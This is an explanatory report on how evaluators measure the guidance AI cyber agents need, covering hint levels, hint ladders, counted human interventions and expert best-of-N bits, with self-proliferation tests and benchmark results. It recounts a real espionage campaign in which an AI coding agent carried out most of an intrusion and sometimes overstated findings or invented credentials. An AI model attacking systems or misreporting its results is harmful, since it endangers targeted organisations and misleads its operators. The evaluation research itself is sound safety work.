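# Measuring how much help an AI cyber agent received

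## Why measure help when an agent fails alone

An AI cyber agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out security tasks on computer systems. AI companies, government institutes and universities test these agents to learn whether they could carry out attacks and whether they could help defenders find weaknesses first. In the simplest test, the evaluator gives the agent a task and records whether it succeeds without help. If the agent fails every time, the evaluator learns little. Some evaluators therefore add guidance until the agent succeeds, and measure how much guidance it took. A help measure is any number that represents how much guidance an agent received or needed.

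### Agents, tasks and guidance

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, uses "agent" to mean a model plus scaffolding that lets it execute shell commands, run code or browse the web. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the agent used in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level security tasks. The agent runs a command, reads the output and updates a memory that holds the original instructions and its last three exchanges, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. Scaffolding can matter more than the model, so a success rate measures the two together. On another benchmark in Yan's survey, a set of 40 emulated networks, Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 networks with the best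 earlier scaffold and in 37 with a newer one called Incalmo.

Most tests of cyber agents use one of two formats. A capture-the-flag task hides a secret string, the flag, inside deliberately vulnerable software. The agent can obtain the string only by exploiting a flaw, so a program can grade the run by comparing strings. A cyber range is an emulated network of several machines where the agent must chain many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range named The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

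Unaided success means that the agent completes the whole task from the standard task description, without guidance. Guidance is anything a person or prepared script supplies beyond that description about how to do the particular task, such as a fact about the target, a rough plan, a mid-run correction, a completed step or working code. It can change results a lot. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark with graded hint levels, GPT-5.5 solved 19% of web tasks on a single attempt without hints and 36% at the first hint level, which reveals where the vulnerable pages are. Guidance can also go uncounted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) notes that a model with internet access may retrieve a published answer, so OpenAI based its capture-the-flag comparison on runs without browsing.

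This report is about measuring the help that people give an AI agent. Uplift trials, which are better known, measure help in the other direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as measuring how far a human participant gets with an AI system's help.

### What ten failures leave open

Suppose an agent fails all ten of its runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10. That chance drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. Ten failures are therefore compatible with an agent that can never do the task and with one that succeeds in a fifth of its runs. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula for the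 upper bound, 1 − α^(1/n) for n runs at confidence level 1 − α. They were writing about small drug trials in which no patient suffers an adverse event, and they warned against concluding from such a trial that the drug is harmless.

Ten runs is typical in this field. AISI gave recent models an average of five runs on its capture-the-flag tasks and between five and fifteen on The Last Ones. If every run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's success rate is 45% after five runs and 18% after fifteen.

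The bootstrap, a common way of computing error bars, also fails when an agent never succeeds. OpenAI uses this method, which draws repeated samples from the recorded attempts and measures how much the result varies. If all ten recorded attempts failed, every resample also contains ten failures, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. OpenAI cautions that its intervals can be too narrow when the pass rate is near 0% and there are few attempts.

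When test-takers of different ability all score at the bottom, the test can't show how they differ. Statisticians call this a floor effect. It happens, for example, when preschool children take an adult intelligence test. The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, had a floor effect when scored by full completions, because no model finished it until April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average but never finished, so by full completions it tied at zero with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

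### Two agents that look the same

An invented exercise on a test network has five steps, which the agent must complete in a fixed order. The table gives the probability that each of two invented agents completes a step, given that it has completed all the earlier ones.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
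| Whole task (product) | 0.02187, about 2.2% | 0.0002187, about 0.022% |

On average, Agent A finishes the exercise once in 46 runs and Agent B once in about 4,600. A is a hundred times as likely to succeed, but an evaluator who gives each agent ten runs will probably not see the difference. A has an 80% chance of scoring 0 of 10 and B has a 99.8% chance, so both score zero in about four out of five such evaluations.

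Partial credit for completed steps does little to distinguish agent A from agent B. A completes an average of 1.12 steps per run and B completes 0.92, because both almost always fail at step 2. Their difference at step 4 barely shows, because A reaches that step in only 8% of runs and B in 0.8%.

If the evaluator completes step 2 for each agent, A succeeds on the rest of the exercise 22% of the time and B 2.2% of the time. Over ten runs, A has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once and B has a 20% chance. A modest amount of help therefore reveals a difference between the agents, as a useful measurement should. If the evaluator completes step 4 as well, both agents succeed 73% of the time and the difference disappears again, this time because both usually succeed.

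OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent and the earlier models o3 and o4-mini on two cyber-range scenarios. The stated purpose was to see how much outside help each model required, as well as whether it could finish. OpenAI ran each scenario in three configurations: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan added, and with part of the solution code. No model solved either scenario in the first two configurations, but all three solved both with high accuracy when given the code. Every model therefore needed more help than the plan, but no more than the code. Intermediate milestones showed partial progress with the plan. In the larger scenario, it got each model reliably as far as a login page and the credentials for it, but no further.

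### What evaluators do with a graded result

Yan points out that a model can score zero on the final outcome whether it never found the flaw or found and reproduced it but could not exploit it. The second case is a warning to the developer. AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they owe extra safeguards, but they cannot test continuously. Shah and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind, describe the usual answer as a safety buffer, which sets the pass mark below the threshold so that there is time to prepare. A buffer needs a measure that can detect progress before a model fully succeeds, and Shah and colleagues add that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvement across scales instead of a binary pass or fail.

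AISI's results in spring 2026 show how quickly a model can go from failing a range to completing it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's second range, Cooling Tower. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The score on The Last Ones had meanwhile risen from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10.

Another reason to measure help is that real attackers can help the agent. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the distance to harm as a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs, AI adds others, and the rungs still missing keep the actor from causing harm. The same model can therefore pose very different risks when used by a novice and by a trained expert. On this view, an agent that fails alone but succeeds after one remark from a professional is already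 useful to professionals, and its unaided score of zero, though accurate, doesn't measure that usefulness.

### Repairing a fault is not giving help

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines in 2024 that distinguish spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if it is unrelated to the underlying capability, a small fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly every other task. Examples include a bug that cuts off the end of the task instructions, broken tools, and refusals on ethical grounds, which a little further training would probably remove. METR tells evaluators to correct every spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning, patching over the problem and continuing, or counting the run as a success. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR advises evaluators to try to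 reduce these on practice tasks beforehand, but any that remain in the actual test still count as failures.

A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real, and METR's way of separating the two suits a help measure well. If the knowledge would be useful on every task, such as today's date or an explanation of how the tools work, the failure is spurious, and the evaluator should include that knowledge in every prompt without counting it as help. If the knowledge matters only for the task at hand, the failure is real, and supplying it counts as help.

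Suppose a faulty terminal ruins half of Agent A's attempts at step 2. Its observed success rate on that step is 0.05 instead of 0.1, and its rate on the whole exercise is 1.1% instead of 2.2%. Fixing the terminal brings the step 2 rate back to 0.1, while telling the agent where to look next raises it above 0.1. Counting the repair as help would understate A's ability, and counting the hint as a repair would overstate it.

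METR has a middle category, tradeoffs, for failures that are easy to fix on one task but perhaps not on all, such as a browsing tool that cannot display one particular website. The guidelines let evaluators either patch these failures during the test or treat any that remain as real, so two careful teams could record different amounts of help for the same run. Incalmo is also hard to classify. One of its components suggests viable next steps to the model. Because it does so on every network, it counts as scaffolding by METR's test, but a person who did the same thing would be giving hints. METR had not run a full evaluation by these rules when it published them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

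### What a help measure has to do

Several current measures express help in bits. A bit is one halving of the possibilities. If an agent has eight equally likely next moves and one of them is right, a hint that rules out four supplies one bit, and a hint that names the right move supplies three. Success rates can also be converted to bits. Agent A's rate of one in 46 corresponds to about 5.5 bits, Agent B's one in 4,600 to about 12.2, and the hundredfold difference between them to 6.6. Expert bits apply this unit to a human expert's choices among actions that the agent proposes. The milestone method starts the agent from a prepared state at each stage and multiplies the stages' success rates, without using hints.

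Whatever the unit, a good help measure meets five requirements.

1. It falls as ability rises. The Alignment Forum post states the premise behind the whole approach: the closer a model is to solving a task, the less assistance it should need. A measure that sometimes charges the abler agent more is measuring something else.
2. It separates Agent A from Agent B. The gap between their scores has to exceed the variation between repeated measurements of the same agent.
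3. It is comparable across tasks. Three hints on one exercise and three on another should stand for similar shortfalls, which is hard to arrange when one hint is a nudge and another gives away the answer.
4. Another evaluator can reproduce it. The same post objects to expert bits partly because the values depend heavily on the expert who oversees the run.
5. It is affordable. To show by brute force that B's success rate lies below A's 2.2%, an evaluator would have to watch B fail 136 times in a row. At the budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that AISI allows for a run on its ranges, that comes to 13.6 billion tokens for one comparison on one task, and it would still leave open how far below A the weaker agent is. A help measure has to cost less than this, with the expert's hours on the bill.

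## Counting hints, information levels and human interventions

The simplest measures of help are counts. An evaluator can record which prepared package of facts an agent needed, how many hints it used, or how often a person stepped in. Counts are easy to compute and explain, but every package, hint or intervention counts as one unit, even though some help the agent far more than others.

### Fixed information levels

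An information level is a fixed set of facts that the evaluator gives the agent before the run. The evaluator ranks the levels from least to most informative, and each one normally includes everything in the level below. The agent attempts the task afresh at every level. The result is a success rate for each level or, more coarsely, the lowest level at which the agent reaches a pass mark.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines four information levels for 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The agent has to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers a known flaw and crashes the program. The input succeeds if it crashes the version from before the developers' repair but not the repaired version.

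- Level 0 gives the agent only the source code of the vulnerable program.
- Level 1, the standard setting, adds a text description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a stack trace, which lists the functions, files and line numbers involved in the crash.
- Level 3 adds the patch (the developers' repair) and the repaired source code.

These levels correspond to situations that real attackers face. At Level 0, the attacker searches for unknown flaws. At Level 1, the attacker has a public vulnerability report but no working exploit. This situation is common, and human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from such a report. Level 3 resembles the period after a vendor has released a patch but before all its customers have installed it, when attackers read the patch to find the flaw. An agent that succeeds at Level 3 but not at Level 1 therefore mainly endangers organisations that are slow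 to update.

*AgentCyberRange*, which a group at Fudan University published in June 2026, adapts this design to larger attacks. In its web exploitation track, the agent looks for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In its post-exploitation track, the agent starts at the entry points of eight emulated company networks, with 156 internal machines in total, and tries to take over as many machines as possible. The two tracks require different knowledge, so each has its own three levels. The table shows what the agent receives at each level and how often GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six systems in the study, succeeded on average over three attempts.

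| Level | Web exploitation: the agent receives | GPT-5.5 | Post-exploitation: the agent receives | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The address of the application | 16.1% | The addresses of the entry points | 31.7% |
| 1 | Also the pages that contain flaws | 32.1% | Also a map of the internal network | 32.5% |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | 33.0% | Also known weaknesses, such as catalogued flaws in particular machines | 46.3% |

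A program checks every claimed success. For example, the agent must read out a random string that the evaluators placed in the database to get credit for a database attack, and must leave a marker file on a machine to get credit for capturing it. The agent has at most two hours per task, with a limit of 150 steps on the web track and 500 on the post-exploitation track.

### Why levels are ranks and not equal units

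GPT-5.5 gained about 17 percentage points on web tasks and about 15 on post-exploitation tasks between the lowest and highest levels. On web tasks, Level 1 added 16.1 points and Level 2 added 0.9, which is one flaw in 110. On post-exploitation tasks, Level 1 added 0.8 points and Level 2 added 13.8. The other systems did not gain in the same proportions, but averaged over all six systems, most of the improvement also came at Level 1 on web tasks and at Level 2 on post-exploitation tasks.

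The agents' failures explain this pattern. On the web track, agents mostly failed because they never reached the vulnerable page. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page and 11% of those six away. A list of vulnerable pages removes this obstacle, and naming the type of flaw adds little once the agent is on the right page. On the post-exploitation track, 113 of the 156 machines are decoys that play no part in the intended attack, and agents wasted many steps on them. A network map shows where the machines are but not which ones are worth attacking, whereas the Level 2 hints point to the weak ones.

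Level numbers are therefore ranks. They show the order of the levels but not how much help separates them, so their average has no fixed meaning. An agent that needs Level 0 on one task and Level 2 on another has the same average as an agent that needs Level 1 on both, but the two may have needed very different amounts of help.

In a small sample, success may not even rise with the information level. GPT-5.5's web success rate on a single attempt rose from 19.1% at Level 0 to 36.4% at Level 1, then fell to 31.8% at Level 2. Chance is the most likely explanation, because the agent's results varied a lot between attempts. Of the 31 flaws it found at least once at Level 0, it found only 17 more than once. Extra text can also distract a model, and these figures don't rule that out.

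The amount of information within one level also differs between tasks. The Level 1 prompt lists a location for every flaw, which also reveals how many flaws there are. It gives 16 locations for the application Mogu-Blog-v2 and 3 for Apache OFBiz. A sample Level 2 prompt for the post-exploitation track gives a catalogue number and the kind of flaw for one service, but only the name and location of another. CyberGym has the same problem at its Level 1, where the descriptions come from the notes that developers wrote when they repaired each flaw. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase these notes and filter out uninformative ones, but some of the remaining descriptions still contain more information than others.

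A hint about location can also show the agent what the grader will accept. *AgentCyberRange* credits only flaws on its reference list, so agents got no credit for other real flaws they sometimes found, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a widely used AI-generation program. An agent at Level 0 can therefore spend steps on real flaws that don't score, while an agent at Level 1 is told which pages count. Some of the 16-point gain may come from knowing where the listed flaws are and not from help with the attack itself.

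Cumulative levels also make it hard to tell which item helped. If an agent succeeds at CyberGym's Level 3 and fails at Level 2, the patch made the difference, but the patch might have been enough without the stack trace. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has a more flexible design. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must turn a known flaw into an attack that runs code without permission. The evaluator can separately include or withhold an input that triggers the flaw, a description and a patch. That allows eight combinations, enough to estimate how much each item helps, alone and together with the others. But the study does not include an ablation, which is an experiment that removes one item at a time to measure its effect. It withholds the patch by default and varies the target's defences and the time limit instead.

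Such an ablation would probably give different answers for different tasks, because the supplied input can be a large part of the solution in one task and only a vague hint in another. In one ExploitGym task, which concerns the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, the input crashed only a debugging version of the program. The ordinary version just produced a harmless error message, so GPT-5.4 had to find another way to trigger the flaw before solving the task. In the tasks taken from CyberGym, by contrast, the supplied input directly triggers a memory error in the target program.

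Levels can also be too far apart. All three models in OpenAI's cyber-range test failed with the rough plan and succeeded with the solution code. They may have needed quite different amounts of help, but the test could not detect differences between those two levels. Using a pass mark loses even more information. GPT-5.5 averaged below 50% at every level of both AgentCyberRange tracks, so a 50% pass mark would give it no score at all and hide the doubling of its web success rate.

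Information levels are easy to reproduce because the evaluator writes each package once and every agent receives the same text. No expert has to watch the runs. The success rate at each level is a sound way to compare agents on one set of tasks. Converting the levels into a single score is misleading, and so is comparing Level 1 on one benchmark with Level 1 on another.

### The hint ladder

A hint ladder is an ordered list of hints, usually from vague to explicit, that the evaluator writes in advance. The evaluator releases one hint each time the agent fails, until the agent succeeds or the list ends. The score is the number of hints released, so a lower score means a more able agent.

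The evaluator also has to decide when to release the next hint. The hint can follow a failed run, a set number of steps without progress, or a request from the agent. An evaluator who waits 50 steps will release more hints than one who waits 200, because some agents would have recovered on their own given the extra time. If the agent has to ask for hints, the hint count partly measures how readily it asks. After each hint, the evaluator must either let the agent continue or restart it. An agent that continues keeps both its progress and its wrong ideas, while a restart removes both.

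*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that covers finding, reproducing and repairing vulnerabilities, uses something close to a single level of hint. After a failed attempt, the agent receives a summary of what it did and targeted feedback before trying again. The second attempt is itself an advantage, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the feedback. More resources can improve results without any new information. In the same benchmark, raising the spending limit from $5 to $10 per task increased Claude Opus 4.5's score from 11.0% to 19.2%.

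Suppose an agent succeeds in a fifth of its attempts without help, and an evaluator gives it a useless hint after each failure, up to two hints. In 29% of trials, the agent will fail at first and then succeed on its second or third attempt, and the evaluator will record that it needed one or two hints. To avoid this error, the evaluator can give the same agent an equal number of fresh attempts without hints and compare the results.

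Agents A and B from the five-step exercise show what a ladder can miss even when the hints work perfectly. Suppose one hint gives away step 2 and another gives away step 4, and each guarantees that the agent completes that step. The table shows each agent's chance of completing the whole exercise.

| Hints given | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 0.022% |
| Step 2 only | 22% | 2.2% |
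| Step 4 only | 7.3% | 0.73% |
| Steps 2 and 4 | 73% | 73% |

Both agents need two hints to pass 50%, so the hint count misses a large difference between them: after the step 2 hint alone, A is ten times as likely to succeed as B. Whether the counts differ also depends on the pass mark. At 20%, A would need one hint and B would need two, but at 25%, both would need two.

The hints also differ in how much they help, though each counts as one hint. The step 2 hint multiplies A's chance of success by 10 and B's by 100, while the step 4 hint multiplies A's by about 3 and B's by about 33. Their order matters too. If the ladder started with step 4, A would have a 47% chance of failing all ten runs after the first hint, compared with 8% if it started with step 2.

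### Agents that exhaust the list

The evaluator can also take an agent up the ladder in a single trial, instead of estimating a success rate for each rung. The agent gets a fresh run without hints. If it fails, it gets another with the step 2 hint, and if it fails again, a last one with both hints. Agent A succeeds with exactly one hint in 21% of trials and Agent B in 2%. But A fails all three runs in 21% of trials and B in 27%, because even with both hints each agent completes the exercise only 73% of the time.

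For these failed trials, the evaluator knows only that two hints were not enough. Statisticians call such data censored, and there are several ways to handle it.

Leaving out the failed trials is the worst option, because it can make a weak agent look strong. An agent that solves one task in ten without help, and fails the other nine after using every hint, would score zero hints, the best possible, if the evaluator averaged only the successes. Another option is to score each failed trial as one more than the number of hints available, which is 3 for a list of two hints. This includes the failures in the average, but the 3 is arbitrary, since the agent might have needed one more hint or ten more. The most informative report gives the share of trials solved after each number of hints and the share that failed after every hint.

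If each exhausted trial scores 3, A averages 1.95 hints and B 2.24. After ten trials per agent, this difference of 0.29 is hardly larger than its standard error of 0.27, which is the typical size of a chance difference. An evaluator could easily miss it or get the order wrong. Those ten trials take nearly 30 runs per agent. If the evaluator instead used 30 runs per agent on the step 2 hint alone, the expected success rates would be 22% and 2.2%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

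So the ladder is an inefficient way to compare these two agents, because many of its runs are at rungs where both almost always fail or both usually succeed. It can still be a good way to find the most informative hint. The evaluator could run the whole ladder a few times, then do most of the runs at the rung where the agents differ.

### Graduated prompting in educational testing

Psychologists used hint ladders with children long before anyone used them with AI agents. Joseph Campione and Ann Brown described graduated prompting, a method they developed in the 1980s, in a 1987 chapter, *Linking dynamic assessment with school achievement*. A child worked on reasoning puzzles, such as continuing a series of letters. If the child got stuck, the tester gave hints from a fixed list, from general ones to an explicit account of the solution. The score was the number of hints the child needed before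 solving such puzzles alone. The tester then counted hints again on altered puzzles to measure how well the child transferred what they had learned. These counts helped predict how much children would improve, beyond what their intelligence test scores predicted.

Online tutoring systems later let researchers collect such data from many students. In their 2009 article *Addressing the assessment challenge with an online system that tutors as it assesses*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger used students' work in one such system, ASSISTment, to predict their scores on an end-of-year state mathematics test. A model that used only records of help and effort, such as hints, attempts and time, predicted the scores better than one that used only whether the answers were right.

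In *The "Assistance" Model* (2011), Wang and Heffernan used the number of hints and attempts a student needed on one question to predict whether the student would get the next one right. Adding this information to standard methods, which used only whether first answers were correct, improved the predictions.

These studies support the idea that the help someone needs contains information that a right-or-wrong score leaves out. They are weaker evidence for counting hints alone, because the 2009 model combined hints with other records, and the 2011 study found an improvement from adding hints and attempts to existing methods, not from replacing them. Students in the tutoring system also request hints themselves, so a high count can reflect impatience as well as a lack of knowledge.

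A student also answers many questions over a school year, so the chance effects of individual hints average out. In the five-step exercise, A and B would each need about 34 trials, or roughly 100 runs, before their average hint counts differed by two standard errors. A cyber evaluator relying on hint counts should therefore use short ladders on many tasks instead of one ladder on a single large range.

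Graduated prompting also measured how quickly the child learned, which most cyber tests do not measure for agents. The hint count reflected learning because the child had to go on to solve similar puzzles without help. A cyber agent normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so its hint count measures how much of the current task it could not do and does not show whether it would need the same hint again on the next task.

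### Counting human interventions

Many studies have let a human work alongside the agent because a person, unlike a prepared hint, can respond to the mistake the agent has just made. The obvious measure of help is the number of times the human stepped in, but it is hard to decide which interventions count as help.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that the first systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) could only produce text. A person had to run every command and paste back the result, so a count of human messages would have been high even if the person never contributed an idea.

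*An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 2023 competition in which student teams used language models to solve capture-the-flag tasks. All the teams ended up using ChatGPT, and the eight teams in the results solved between 2 and 12 of 26 tasks. Most solutions took more than one exchange, commonly because ChatGPT refused on safety grounds, needed a file the team had not supplied, or needed the team to report a program's output. None of these involves guidance about how to solve the task. METR's guidelines would treat the refusals as spurious failures, and a modern agent opens files and reads program output itself.

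The same researchers also ran tests with a human in the loop, who could give hints, ask leading questions, and confirm or correct the model's answers. They counted a task as failed after three wrong outputs in a row. In one case, DeepSeek Coder failed with automatic feedback alone but solved the task after a single short instruction to generate an image with its Python code. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that a brief, precise remark is sometimes enough. However, the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much help the model received, because a single intervention could equally well have been the complete solution.

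### AutoPenBench's assisted agent

By late 2024, agents could run their own commands, and human help had become more like guidance. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared an autonomous agent with an assisted one, both using GPT-4o, on 33 tasks. In the assisted version, a person divided the task into sub-tasks and gave them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each sub-task alone and then wrote a report, which the person could use to change the plan before giving the next instruction.

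The autonomous agent solved 21% of the tasks and the assisted agent 64%. The gain was largest on the 11 tasks based on real, publicly known vulnerabilities, where the success rate rose from 9% to 73%. On four cryptography tasks it rose only from 0% to 25%. The guidance seems to have helped most when the agent had suitable tools but strayed from a workable approach. The assisted agent identified the vulnerability in all 11 real-world tasks, while the autonomous agent did so in about half.

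Besides human help, the two agents differed in how their memory was managed. Whenever the assisted agent finished a sub-task, its own short report replaced its working memory. Gioacchini and colleagues list this clean-up among the advantages because it removes uninformative text that can confuse the model. An autonomous agent could clear its memory in the same way without a human, so part of the 43-point gain may be due to better scaffolding. Testing an autonomous agent that clears its memory at the same points would separate the two effects.

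A count of interventions gives every instruction equal weight, even though some give more help than others. One example of the assisted agent's instructions has eight lines. Two of them ask the agent to find the flag and submit it, which adds almost nothing to the original task. Another tells the agent to keep exploring. But one tells it that it has made a mistake with a particular program and has not yet gained full control of the machine, a diagnosis the agent had failed to make.

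Fixing the sub-tasks in advance, as Cybench does, would make the help easier to reproduce. But it would also prevent the human from responding to the agent's mistakes, which was the reason for involving a human. When the human is free to respond, the number of interventions depends on that person's patience and skill. A cautious supervisor may intervene five times where an expert would wait and make one decisive remark.

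### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known count of human interventions comes from a real attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how GTG-1002, a group Anthropic judged to be Chinese state-sponsored, used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that humans intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. These included the decisions to move from reconnaissance to active attack, to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and to choose which data to take.

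The percentage depends on how one measures work. Suppose a campaign lasts 50 hours, the agent issues 10,000 commands, and a human makes five decisions that take an hour each. The human share is 10% by time and 0.05% by number of actions. The count of decision points also omits the work people did to choose the targets and build the framework that directed Claude. Someone had to check Claude's results too, because it sometimes overstated its findings or invented credentials that did not work.

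The number of decision points is more concrete, but it is not comparable with counts from other settings. AutoPenBench's example has eight instructions for one small practice machine, which is more than the number of decision points counted for an international espionage campaign.

The human decisions in the campaign also differ from hints, because a person who approves the next stage of an attack gives the agent permission but may give it no knowledge. The agent might have done equally well if nobody had checked, or it might have failed without a correction that came with the approval. Finding out would require running the same attack again without the human, but a real campaign happens only once. The figure of four to six interventions is how often people took part, and the agent may have needed none, some or all of them.

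## Expert help expressed in bits

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed expert best-of-N, a method that measures help in bits. The agent proposes N actions, and the expert can only pick from these and can't write hints. The evaluator can therefore calculate how much information each pick contains and avoid counting unequal interventions as equal.

### How expert best-of-N works

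Phuong and colleagues developed the method to test self-proliferation, an agent's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the resources to keep them running. UK Government BEIS's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the guide to a public version of these tests, lists ten tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a language model and creating a Bitcoin wallet. Like cyber tasks, they take many steps with a command line and a web browser, though most are not attacks.

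The expert comes in only after simpler tests have failed. The evaluator first uses the milestone method, with a prepared starting state for each stage. If the agent fails a stage in all ten unguided runs, the evaluator repeats that stage with an expert:

1. The evaluator samples 16 possible next actions from the agent instead of one.
2. Software ranks the 16 by the probability that the model assigns to each, with the most probable first.
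3. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that makes progress.
4. The agent carries out that action, and the evaluator charges log2(i(i+1)) bits, where i is the action's position in the list.
5. The cycle repeats until the agent completes the stage or runs out of steps. The sum of the charges is the agent's expert bits.

Taking the first useful action, even if a later one is better, keeps the number of bits counted as help as low as possible and leaves less to the expert's taste. The expert still has to judge whether an action will make progress before seeing its result.

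The bit count includes only the expert's picks. In the public version, a person also approves every action by default, to prevent actions such as sending spam or deleting files, but these approvals add no bits. The agent also gets up to three retries if the software cannot read the format of its answer. These retries add no bits either, which fits METR's distinction between repairing a fault and giving help.

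The expert cannot add an action missing from the list. If an agent needs a particular command and never proposes it, the agent fails, even if one sentence of advice would have solved the problem. Expert best-of-N therefore measures how much help an agent needs choosing among its proposed actions, but it cannot measure the effect of giving the agent a new fact.

### Where the charge comes from

Naming an option that had probability p takes −log2(p) bits. To count the bits in an expert's pick from a ranked list, the evaluator needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities, one for each position, fixed before the expert looks at the list. Phuong and colleagues chose 1/(i(i+1)) for position i, which gives 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

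In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out that this prior sums to one over an endless list, as probabilities must. Because 1/(i(i+1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), the sum of the first n terms is (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + ... + (1/n − 1/(n+1)). Everything cancels except 1 − 1/(n+1), which approaches one as n grows. A list of 16 covers 16/17 of the probability, and the remaining 6% is for useful actions that would have come later.

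The negative logarithm of 1/(i(i+1)) is log2(i(i+1)), the charge in step 4. The table compares it with the charges under two other priors.

| Position of the pick | Charge under 1/(i(i+1)) | Charge under 1/2^i | Charge if all 16 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| 2 | 2.58 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6.17 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 8.09 | 16 | 4 |

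If all candidates had equal probabilities, an agent would gain nothing by ranking the right action first. Under 1/2^i, choosing the sixteenth candidate would count as 16 bits of help, compared with 1 bit for the first. Højmark and colleagues consider 1/(i(i+1)) a reasonable choice because it falls with i but spreads the probability more effectively than 1/2^i. It is still a convention and isn't based on data about how often the first or the eighth candidate turns out to be useful.

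Suppose an agent needs five actions to complete a stage, and the expert picks the candidates in positions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2. These choices count as 1 + 1 + 3.58 + 1 + 2.58 bits of help, or 9.17 bits in total. Adding bits is the same as multiplying the priors, so 9.17 bits corresponds to a probability of 1 in 576. When Højmark and colleagues used this conversion to estimate an agent's chance of completing a stage alone, the estimates fell far below the real success rates.

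### What affects an agent's expert bits

The number of bits of help counted for an action depends on the action's rank. An action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long actions tend to rank low. An action of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of 12%. One of 60 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of 4.6%, even though each token is more likely. If the right action is a long command, its length adds to the bits of help counted.

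Duplicate samples also raise the bit count. If the eight most probable samples are the same wrong command and the ninth is right, picking the ninth counts as 6.49 bits of help when the duplicates stay in the list, and 2.58 bits when the evaluator removes them, as Phuong and colleagues did.

In the five-step exercise, Agent A completes step 2 in a tenth of its attempts and Agent B in a hundredth. Suppose the step takes one action, and each of the 16 proposals on an agent's list is right with those probabilities, regardless of its rank. When the list contains a right action, A needs 4.9 bits of help on average and B needs 5.7, a small gap given the tenfold difference in ability. The agents differ more in how often their lists contain a right action, which is 81% of the time for A and 15% for B.

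An average that covers only successful runs would therefore hide most of the difference between the two agents. Højmark and colleagues, who used three expert-guided runs per task, left out failed runs because a success probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits. The same problem arises with agents that exhaust a hint ladder, and the remedy in both cases is to report the share of failed runs next to the average number of bits.

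*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on a family of open language models, gives expert bits for one of those models and two earlier Google models on the ten self-proliferation tasks. All three models scored zero without help.

| Model | Whole tasks completed | Stages completed | Expert bits for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
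| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

Expert bits rank the models in the same order as completed stages do, which is mild evidence that expert bits track ability. *Gemma 2* has no error bars for the totals, so it is hard to tell whether the 5% gap between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemma 2 is due to chance.

The totals are also surprisingly large. A pick from a list of 16 adds at most 8.09 bits, so even the lowest total would require at least 1,366 expert picks, all from the bottom of the list, or more than 4,000 at 2.58 bits per pick. More likely, much of the total comes from stages that an agent could not finish even with the expert, for which Phuong and colleagues had a last resort that needs no picks.

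### The probability of a reference solution

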